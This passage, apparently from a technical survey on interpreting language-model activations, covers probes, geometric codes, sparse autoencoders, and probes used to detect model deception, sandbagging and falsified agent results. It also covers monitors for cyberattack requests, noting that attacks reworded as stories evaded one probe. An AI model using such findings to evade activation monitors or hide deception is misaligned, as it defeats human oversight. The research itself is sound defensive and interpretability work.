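So the failure of the black-and-white probes was weak evidence about whether the network represented the board. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. They changed a disc's owner by adding a direction to the activations, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same probe accuracies, rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the layers.

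Using a more powerful probe from the start does not safely solve the problem. Nanda points out that such a probe could itself compute the board state from simpler information, such as the list of moves. Li and colleagues had partly guarded against this by training the same non-linear probes on an untrained network, where the probes still had an error rate of about 25%.

### Looking too early or at the wrong token

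A linear probe can miss a concept that the network represents if it reads activations from the wrong point in the network. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe for whether a square was empty was 76.8% accurate just before the first attention heads and 98.9% accurate just after them. Each token in Othello-GPT is one move, so until attention brings in the earlier moves, an activation vector contains information about only the latest one. The lower accuracy reflects the information missing from that vector and is poor evidence about what the network as a whole represents.

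Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave Mistral 7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The model copies the day to the last token at layers 15 to 17, so a researcher who measured the last token at layer 10 could miss the day, even though the model had already represented it at the token "Monday".

### Days and months on a circle

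Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the months around another. If $\alpha$ is the number of the day, counting Monday as 0, its ideal position is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
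| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

In this simplified picture, a text that mentions no day is at (0, 0). Monday also has a coordinate of 0 on the second axis, so a researcher who measured only that axis could not tell a text that mentions Monday from one that mentions no day. For months, the formula uses 12 instead of 7, and April, which is number 3, is at (0, 1), with a coordinate of 0 on the first axis.

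Averaging makes this problem worse, because each column in the table adds up to 0. If every day is equally common, this plane contributes nothing to the difference of means between texts with and without a day. Distance from the centre would still show that a day is present, because it is 1 for every day. Engels and colleagues also found a separate "intensity" direction, so a single direction may still show that some day is present, though not which one.

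A small coordinate can still be evidence against a specific day. Along the direction for Monday, (1, 0), Monday scores 1 and no other day scores above 0.62. In the idealised picture, a score of 0.3 therefore rules out Monday but leaves open whether the text mentions another day.

The models use these circles. When the researchers moved the state to another day's position on the circle and set everything else to its average, the effect in early layers was almost as large as when they replaced the whole activation vector. But directions learned at one layer did not always work at another. Moving the state along a circle learned at layer 8 made Mistral favour the new day by 2.58 in log-odds at that layer, but had almost no effect at layer 6. Another version of the plane, built from sparse-autoencoder directions at layer 8, still had an effect of 2.32 at layer 6, so the day was represented there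 even though the first set of directions did not capture it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous range. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B around it from an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed near one day's spoke but moved towards the centre. At an even split between two days, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt specified one day. A smaller value can therefore mean that the day is uncertain.

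The surrounding text matters even more. In web text, a single day's position typically varied by 0.65 times the circle's radius, mostly because context moved all seven days together. For each text, Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average position over seven versions that differed only in the day, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. If a text shifted all the days by (−0.6, 0), Monday would score only 0.4 along its own direction, less than Tuesday scores along that direction without the shift.

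Their results on time of day show that a researcher can look for a concept in a sensible place and miss it. The model represents the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle of days also represents the hour. But Gupta and colleagues found that phrases such as "very rainy" move it about as far. Steering the state along the circle, up to halfway to the next day, changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

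### Numbers on a spiral

Some concepts need more than two dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation vector for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times a list of nine values: $a$ itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and the circles together form a generalised spiral. For 25, the list is

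$$(25,\ \ -1,\,0,\ \ 1,\,0,\ \ -1,\,0,\ \ 0,\,1)$$

Four of the nine values for 25 are 0, although 25 has a definite position on every circle. The linear coordinate also gives little indication of whether the number is odd, since 24 and 25 are neighbours on it, while the cosine with period 2 changes from 1 to −1 between them.

To test the spiral in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation vector with the fitted spiral for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A spiral fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But for division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the spiral did worse than a general nine-dimensional summary of the activations. They take this as a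 sign that the spiral misses some structure.

### Information in the size of a coordinate

A researcher can find a curved code by measuring enough dimensions, because the code lies in a fixed set of them. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a code that this method misses. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks stored each token along its own direction, wherever it occurred in the sequence, and encoded its position by the magnitude along that direction.

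Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$(1,0)+0.1\,(0,1)+0.01\,(1,0)=(1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The network can recover the sequence by taking the largest part, A, and subtracting it. That leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the largest part is B, and subtracting B leaves (0.01, 0), which is the final A. A threshold that removed 0.01 as noise would therefore remove the third token. "The third token is A" has no direction of its own, because its direction would be the same as the one for "the first token is A".

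In networks with 64 dimensions, replacing a token by exchanging part of the state along fixed directions worked at most 1% of the time. Adding the difference between two tokens, scaled for the position, worked 87% of the time. Neither linear nor ordinary non-linear probes could decode the sequence, but a probe that removed one token after another was almost perfect. So even when a flexible probe fails, the information may still be in the state.

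Csordás and colleagues have not shown that large transformers use such codes. Their larger networks, with 512 dimensions or more, had a separate linear subspace for each position. The closest evidence for transformers comes from the small attention-only model in *Order by Scale*.

### Searching for subspaces and clusters

Several methods from 2026 look for concepts without assuming that each has a single direction. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* models a concept with many possible values, such as the day of the week, as an affine subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through zero. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, writes the subspace as all the points $Lc+b$, where $b$ is a fixed starting point, $L$ contains the directions and $c$ contains the coordinates along them. A single direction is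 the special case with one coordinate.

To test a subspace, a researcher draws random points from it, puts them into the model and reads the output. If the subspace represents animals, every output should be about animals. This test measures precision, and the method also measures recall, which is how much of the concept the subspace covers. Recall matters more for showing that a concept is absent, because a value that the subspace doesn't cover can be present and still give a small coordinate.

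Using a larger subspace makes a small reading better evidence that the concept is absent, but it raises the baseline that a large reading has to exceed. In $n$ dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a projection of length about $\sqrt{k/n}$ onto a subspace with $k$ dimensions. With $n = 4{,}096$, this length is about 0.02 for a single direction and 0.16 for a subspace with 100 dimensions.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as dense clusters of activation vectors, which can have any shape, rather than as flat subspaces. Across nine versions of four model families, the method assigned a median of 45% of tokens to a cluster, with the share falling from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. It classed the rest as noise or uncertain, which doesn't show that they represent no concept. The method also scales every activation vector to length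 1 before clustering. In the recurrent-network example, this would make the vectors for the sequences A and A, A, A identical.

### A secret word that one readout missed

Readouts that produce words also miss some of what a model represents. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some versions gave hints without saying the word, and others refused to help. The researchers then looked for the word in the activations.

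Linear probes identified the secret word at least 98% of the time, even when the model was answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" The researchers also tried a vocabulary readout, applying the logit lens to the average difference between the trained and original models' activations and checking how high the secret word ranked. It ranked high when the model was giving hints, but for refusals and unrelated questions, some results were close to those for shuffled labels. Someone using only this readout might have concluded that the word was absent.

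But the probes could have scored well by recognising each version of the model from some trace of its training other than the secret word. Each version had only one secret word, and the probes were trained and tested on texts from the same versions. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the accuracy alone does not show that the concept itself can be decoded. They also report that probes transferred between versions trained in different ways, which makes a quirk of one version a less likely explanation.

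The study was mainly about activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles were worse at finding a secret word, such as "leaf", if they had been trained on a model that hides the same word. Among models trained only on the secret-word task to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

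These oracles still contained the information. When the model was giving hints, a probe on the "leaf" oracle's activations identified which of the five secret words the model was hiding with 93% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. But for models hiding "leaf", the oracle's output matrix typically ranked that word 8,788th, compared with third in the oracle trained on the original model. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word. The study covers one model family and five words, and the effect was weaker for models trained to refuse.

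Other readouts miss different things. A sparse-autoencoder feature can stay at zero even when its concept is present, because a more specific feature activates instead (feature absorption). The Jacobian lens misses character counts.

### When a small value is evidence of absence

A small value is evidence of absence only if the readout would probably have given a large one had the concept been present. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $s$ is the share of positive cases that exceed the threshold and $f$ the share of negative cases that do, then a value below the threshold multiplies the odds that the concept is present by

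$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose that 1 in 5 transcripts in an audit involves deception and that 1% of the honest ones exceed the threshold.

| Deceptive transcripts that exceed the threshold | Factor for a small value | Probability of deception after a small value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 40% | 0.61 | 13% |
| 1% | 1 | 20% |

In the bottom row, the readout doesn't vary with deception, so a small value leaves the probability of deception unchanged. This can be hard to notice when a concept is rare. If only 1 in 1,000 transcripts involves deception, then 99.9% of the low-scoring ones are honest even with this readout, because nearly all transcripts are honest.

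Estimating $s$ requires many cases where the concept is known to be present. If a readout detects the concept in all $n$ independent cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. With 20 cases, this upper limit is 14%, and lowering it to 1% requires about 300 cases.

The positive cases also have to match the audited cases as closely as a baseline's comparison texts do, with the concept present at a similar strength. Success with a related concept is weak evidence that a test will work for the audited one. In models that hid both "leaf" and "moon", Bersia and Gaintseva found that the "leaf" oracles gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", so a test on "moon" would have wrongly suggested that they could detect "leaf". The way the concept arises also matters, since the lie detectors that Cooney tested did much worse on trained lies than on prompted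 ones.

Adding the concept direction to an activation vector always raises the coordinate, whether or not the model represents the concept along that direction, so checking that it rises does not test sensitivity. Training a model to keep a known secret is more informative, because the researcher knows what information the model has without choosing how the model stores it.

Without such a test, "not found" is a better description than "absent". Lee and colleagues use the label "representation not found" for relations such as a company and its chief executive, whose names rarely occur together in text. Studies of GPT-J and OLMo 7B found linear representations for relations whose names often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations whose names rarely do.

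A sensitivity test shows only that a method can detect the kind of code found in the positive cases. Csordás and colleagues worried that their search for linear codes might not work on small networks, so they also tried it on networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input, and it succeeded. Its failure on the original small networks is therefore good evidence that they had no linear code of the kind tested, but not that they failed to store the sequence, since they repeated it correctly at least 95% of the time.

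## How concept coordinates compare with trained probes

A linear probe also scores an activation vector by its inner product with a direction, so its score resembles a coordinate. But a coordinate measures how far the activation lies along the direction, while a probe's score measures how strongly the activation indicates one label over the other, based on the texts used to train the probe.

### From a coordinate to log-odds

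The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It gives a state $h$ the score $s=w\cdot h+b$ and converts the score into the probability that the concept is present, $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the average loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a text with the concept and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a text without it. If the concept is fear, a frightening text has a loss of 0.11 when the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when the probe gives it 0.1. Texts that the probe gets wrong or only just gets right therefore have most of the influence on training.

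Solving the formula for $s$ gives $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the score is the log-odds of the concept. Suppose the coordinates $x$ of frightening and calm texts follow bell curves with means $m_1$ and $m_0$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two kinds of text are equally common. The ideal score is then

$$s=\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{m_1+m_0}{2}\right)$$

In the earlier example, frightening texts average 24 along the fear direction and calm ones 20. If the standard deviation within each group is 1.5, the probe gives a state at 24 a score of 3.6, which is a 97% probability that the text is frightening. If it is 8, the score is 0.13, or 53%. The state is equally far along the fear direction either way, but calm texts reach 24 much more often when the standard deviation is 8. A score twice as high therefore doesn't mean twice as much fear.

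A probe's score also depends on how common the concept was in the probe's training data. If a probe is trained on equal numbers of frightening and calm texts and is then used on transcripts of which 1 in 1,000 is frightening, its log-odds will be too high by $\ln 999$, or about 6.9. A score of 5 then means a probability of 13% instead of 99.3%. This correction assumes that only the proportion of frightening texts has changed.

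A trained probe's scores have no fixed scale either. If a direction separates the training texts perfectly, doubling every weight always reduces the loss, so the weights grow until regularisation (a penalty on large weights) stops them or training ends. Raw scores are also hard to compare across models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a toxicity score of 102.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B.

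### Difference of means against logistic regression

Difference of means requires only two averages. A probe has to fit thousands of weights together, and when there are fewer training texts than weights, many directions can separate the classes perfectly. But a probe can correct for concepts that overlap with the target, as a decoding direction does, provided those concepts vary in its training data.

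Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they trained on true statements that followed a system prompt describing the assistant as honest or deceptive. They tested both methods on new kinds of text and measured AUROC.

Difference of means did best, at 0.992, on a test set that resembled the training data, where the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the system prompt differed. In role-play scenarios where the replies differed, logistic regression did best, at 0.706. Logistic regression also led on real conversations labelled for high stakes, by 0.774 to 0.737, while difference of means led on sycophancy about arithmetic, at 0.879. Scores varied far more between test sets than between methods. The researchers had picked the layers using difference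 of means, which slightly favours it.

They used AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores. A logistic score has a natural threshold at zero, but a raw projection does not, and they think no threshold is comparable between the methods or between familiar and new data.

### Companions that a probe uses without needing them

A probe can rely on a feature that tends to occur with the concept, even when the concept alone would give perfect accuracy. Suppose four training texts vary in fear and in whether they take place at night, and the model stores these as separate numbers.

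| Training text | Label | Fear | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly frightening, at night | Frightening | 1 | 1 |
| Terrifying, by day | Frightening | 3 | −1 |
| Mildly calm, by day | Calm | −1 | −1 |
| Very calm, at night | Calm | −3 | 1 |

Night is equally common in both classes, so it cancels in the difference of means, (4, 0). A logistic probe trained for long enough on separable data instead approaches the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training text as far as possible from the boundary. Along (1, 0), the nearest texts are 1 from the boundary. Along (0.71, 0.71), all four texts are 1.41 from it, so the classifier gives night as much weight as fear. A mildly frightening story set by day, (1, −1), scores 0, and the probe can't classify it.

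Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved the general result that a max-margin probe will use a companion if it separates the labels on the texts nearest the boundary of a clean probe. Difference of means avoids this problem here only because night is balanced overall.

This result also weakens one kind of evidence that a model uses a concept. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use a given concept, then removed that concept with INLP, the method used in amnesic probing of BERT. Because the classifiers did not use the concept, their accuracy should not have changed. In one experiment, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the removed concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with contradiction in the data used for removal,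 accuracy eventually fell to chance. A fall in accuracy after removal can therefore mean that INLP removed something else the model needed. Elazar and colleagues' finding that BERT kept its accuracy without phrase boundaries is safer, because removing too much would have made a fall more likely.

To measure a probe's reliance on a companion, Kumar and colleagues look at texts where the usual pairing breaks, such as frightening stories by day and calm ones at night. They compare the probe's accuracy there, $A$, with the accuracy $A^*$ of a probe trained on texts where the companion never varies:

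$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{A}{A^*}\right|$$

If the original probe is 60% accurate on these texts and the clean probe 90%, the spuriousness score is 0.33. The test works only for correlated concepts that the researcher has labelled.

### Control tasks and the information dispute

A powerful probe can also memorise answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this using ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the grammatical links between words, the control task gave each word a random rule, such as always linking it to the first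 word of the sentence.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

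The large non-linear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one at tagging parts of speech, but its selectivity is 21.5 points lower. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer.

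*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that a good probe need not be bad at memorising. Learning words involves a lot of memorisation, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate of how much information a vector contains. But the paper also argues that even a perfect probe would tell us only about language, not about BERT, because BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

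In the paper's experiments, parts of speech in English had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Probes on BERT's vectors reduced this to 0.23 bits, and probes on static word vectors reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's use of context gained only 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than the static vectors. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than the static ones, so these results show only that the information was harder to extract from BERT's vectors using probes with limited training data.

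The paper acknowledges a reply to its argument, which is that a model may make existing information easier to extract even if it adds none. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring ease of extraction by counting the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that is complicated or needs many examples makes the message longer.

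The reply is especially strong for deception. A model that says "I do not know the answer" may be lying or telling the truth, depending on what it knows. A reader with only the transcript has little evidence of which. Someone who also has the model's weights could in principle work it out, so the activation vector adds no information beyond the text and weights. But if a simple probe can tell the two cases apart, it saves a great deal of work.

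Random labels are also an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one method predicted randomly assigned parts of speech with 74% accuracy. It argues that the control's assumption is wrong, because a model's vectors identify the word and so may contain what is needed to recover its label. A control also has to test for the particular shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from written reasoning will help a model recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, the real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control probes, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen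 2.5 7B.

### Probes for deception

Much recent work on deception builds on a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. To train it, researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same true statement as its reply. They fit a logistic regression to predict from the activation vectors which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens so that the regression can't just detect whether the finished statement is true.

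The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests involving insider trading and deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations, and Bajwa and Poesio report 0.964 on role-play. It also sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play. This is unsurprising because the training labels record whether the model was told to play a deceptive person, and a model writing a villain's lines is doing that too.

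Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, where its mean AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 where the instructions openly told the model to lie. On the worst dataset, where pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, which means the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, and the choice of facts 2.5%. Using instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on the worst dataset from 0.374 to 0.697.

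Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The original probe may have missed information that was present, but a probe trained on a dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks, so the high scores don't establish that deception itself is so easy to decode.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) offer better evidence that useful information goes unused. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception. They also restricted the probes to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most, while still learning the weights only from role-play.

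| Probe | Report on insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activation vector | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by a language model from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained on role-play can thus do nearly as well as one trained on the target, but ordinary training gives too much weight to components that don't transfer. Someone trying to detect an unknown form of deception would have no test labels to use in choosing components. The language model chose components without those labels, and this recovered most of the lost performance in one case and a quarter in the other.

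Transfer also depends on the layer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on prompts that instructed a model to deceive were 87% accurate on spontaneous deceptive responses at layer 35 and 50% accurate at layer 20. Even perfect transfer can come from a shared format. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about history had an AUROC of 1.000 on geography and science. Every lie followed a "fiction game" template and every honest answer followed a short direct question, so the probe may have detected only the template, as the paper acknowledges.

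The angle between two truthfulness probes gives some indication of whether one will work on the other's data. The correlation between ordinary cosine and transfer was only 0.59, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations predicts transfer almost perfectly. With this weighting, the inner product of two probes' weights equals the covariance of their scores, so differences between the probes have little effect along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

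### Lies and honest denials in the same words

In the newest large comparison, neither method was consistently better. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, this direction had a mean AUROC of 0.899 across five datasets of lies, compared with 0.778 for an instruction-pair probe at the same layer. On a separate set of lies, the two scored almost the same, at 0.977 and 0.971. On Qwen2.5-72B, the direction averaged 0.441, which is worse than chance. Across eight datasets from an outside competition, the probe scored 0.784 and the direction 0.705.

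One dataset contains lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe's AUROC there was 0.936, only slightly above the 97.5th percentile for random directions, which was 0.926. Denials of knowledge made up 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so anything that responds to the wording of a denial will get a high AUROC.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The role-play direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which scored up to 0.733. The probe scored 0.779. A knowledge direction, the difference of means between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, scored 0.793, although it was built without any of the model's lies. The last two scores suggest that the activations reflect whether the model knows the answer, but they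 don't prove it, because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions. The knowledge direction also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

### A good ranking with no detections

The probe with the AUROC of 0.936 caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. AUROC compares lies with honest answers from the same dataset, while the threshold came from other text. If all the lies score −3 and all the honest answers score −6, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 2 catches nothing. Setting a threshold on each dataset's own honest answers avoids that mismatch but requires labelled examples from the setting. Even then, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught an average of 32% of lies across the five datasets, and the role-play direction caught 47%.

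Probes that monitor agents also miss many cases at strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected 56.8% of the positive trajectories at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. Those false-positive rates are per turn, and a trajectory contains many turns, so the share of honest trajectories with at least one false alarm would be higher. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists the unit over which alarms are counted, and whether the threshold carries over to new settings, among the things to audit before relying on an activation monitor.

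A detector trained on one dataset can also raise too many false alarms to be practical on another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that, for Qwen models, detectors transferred this way flagged more than 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of deceptive ones.

### Probes as deployed monitors

A developer who wants to block harmful requests doesn't need to know exactly what a probe represents, provided it makes few mistakes. The main attraction of probes is that they take little extra compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data for probes trained on synthetic text, and recommends them as a first filter before a check that takes more compute. Results can vary a lot between implementations.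 Bajwa and Poesio's probe of the same type scored only 0.755 on conversations where the original reached about 0.96. They suggest that their smaller model explains the gap, but they also report that the original researchers' probe lost only about 0.03 on average between the 70-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter one.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The researchers chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The table gives results on new test data. The long prompts surround a request with code, and most contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

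| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

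Averaging a probe's token scores over a long prompt hides a short attack. If 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score −1, the mean is −0.999. Using only the highest scores solves that problem, but then any of the hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can cause a false alarm. Averaging over a short moving window reduces both errors, and the researchers selected a probe that does this, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

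The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either achieved alone, though the error bars were wide. This use of the score requires only that errors be more common near the threshold, not that the score measure an amount of malice.

Interpretation matters again when somebody tries to evade the monitor. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. If a probe relies partly on the usual vocabulary of attacks, an attacker may evade it by making the same request in different words. People can discover this without understanding the probe, but understanding it would help a developer anticipate which disguises will work.

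### What accuracy and a single score support

A probe's high accuracy on new texts shows that a linear readout can recover the labels on similar texts. Control tasks and matched wording help rule out memorisation and surface cues, but none of this shows that the model uses the information. When Palit and colleagues disabled components that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the choice of the next token, the score in Gemma-2-2B fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next token never changed. Those components might still affect later tokens, but the probe's accuracy does not show whether they do.

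A single high score shows that a state resembles the probe's positive training examples more than its negative ones. For a probe trained on instruction pairs, that means the state resembles that of a model told to play a deceptive person. An auditor needs the base rate and the scores of honest texts from the same setting to turn the score into a probability of deception. Extremely high scores need particular care because the formula extrapolates without limit. With the earlier fear probe, a coordinate of 40 would give log-odds of 32, which is near certainty, even though no training text had a coordinate near 40. Such a state may be unlike anything in the training data.

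A trained probe is the better choice for a monitor when there are many labelled examples from the monitor's setting, including examples of the concepts most likely to cause false alarms. Difference of means suits cases where there are few examples but the researcher can balance the companions. It is also usually the safer starting point for steering. When Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama along the difference-of-means direction for role-play, the rate at which it disclosed an unfavourable fact fell from 48% to 20%, while steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect. Bajwa and Poesio also found difference of means better at changing the model's judgements about deception and high stakes, but not about sycophancy.

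Computing both readouts takes almost no extra work, and a disagreement between them can be useful. In the example with fear and anger, the purely angry state scored high along the fear direction but low with a probe trained on texts where anger varied widely. An auditor who saw that gap would know to look for another concept before reporting fear.

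## How concept coordinates compare with sparse-autoencoder features

Difference of means and trained probes both start from a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activation vectors, and researchers name them afterwards. The projection of an activation vector onto a fear direction is the same whatever else the researcher measures, but whether an SAE's fear feature is active can depend on which other directions the SAE has learned.

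### From a state to a sparse code

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the equations for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The encoder gives every dictionary entry $j$ a score, which is the inner product of the state $h$ with a weight vector $w_j$, plus a constant $c_j$. Each entry has its own threshold $\theta_j$. The SAE sets a score below the threshold to zero and keeps any other score as the feature activation:

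$$z_j=\begin{cases}w_j\cdot h+c_j&\text{if this is at least }\theta_j\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Nearly all entries end up at zero, so researchers call the list $z$ a sparse code. The decoder multiplies each activation by that entry's direction $d_j$ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $b_0$, to rebuild the state. Training lowers a loss with two terms:

$$\hat h=b_0+\sum_j z_j\,d_j,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

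The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state $\hat h$. In the second, $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active entries, so each additional active entry adds $\lambda$ to the loss.

Each entry therefore has two vectors, whose names are easy to confuse because the encoder's weights $w_j$ are a decoding direction and the decoder's $d_j$ is an encoding direction. Jørgensen and Hansen follow Haufe and colleagues in taking the decoder's direction as the feature's representation.

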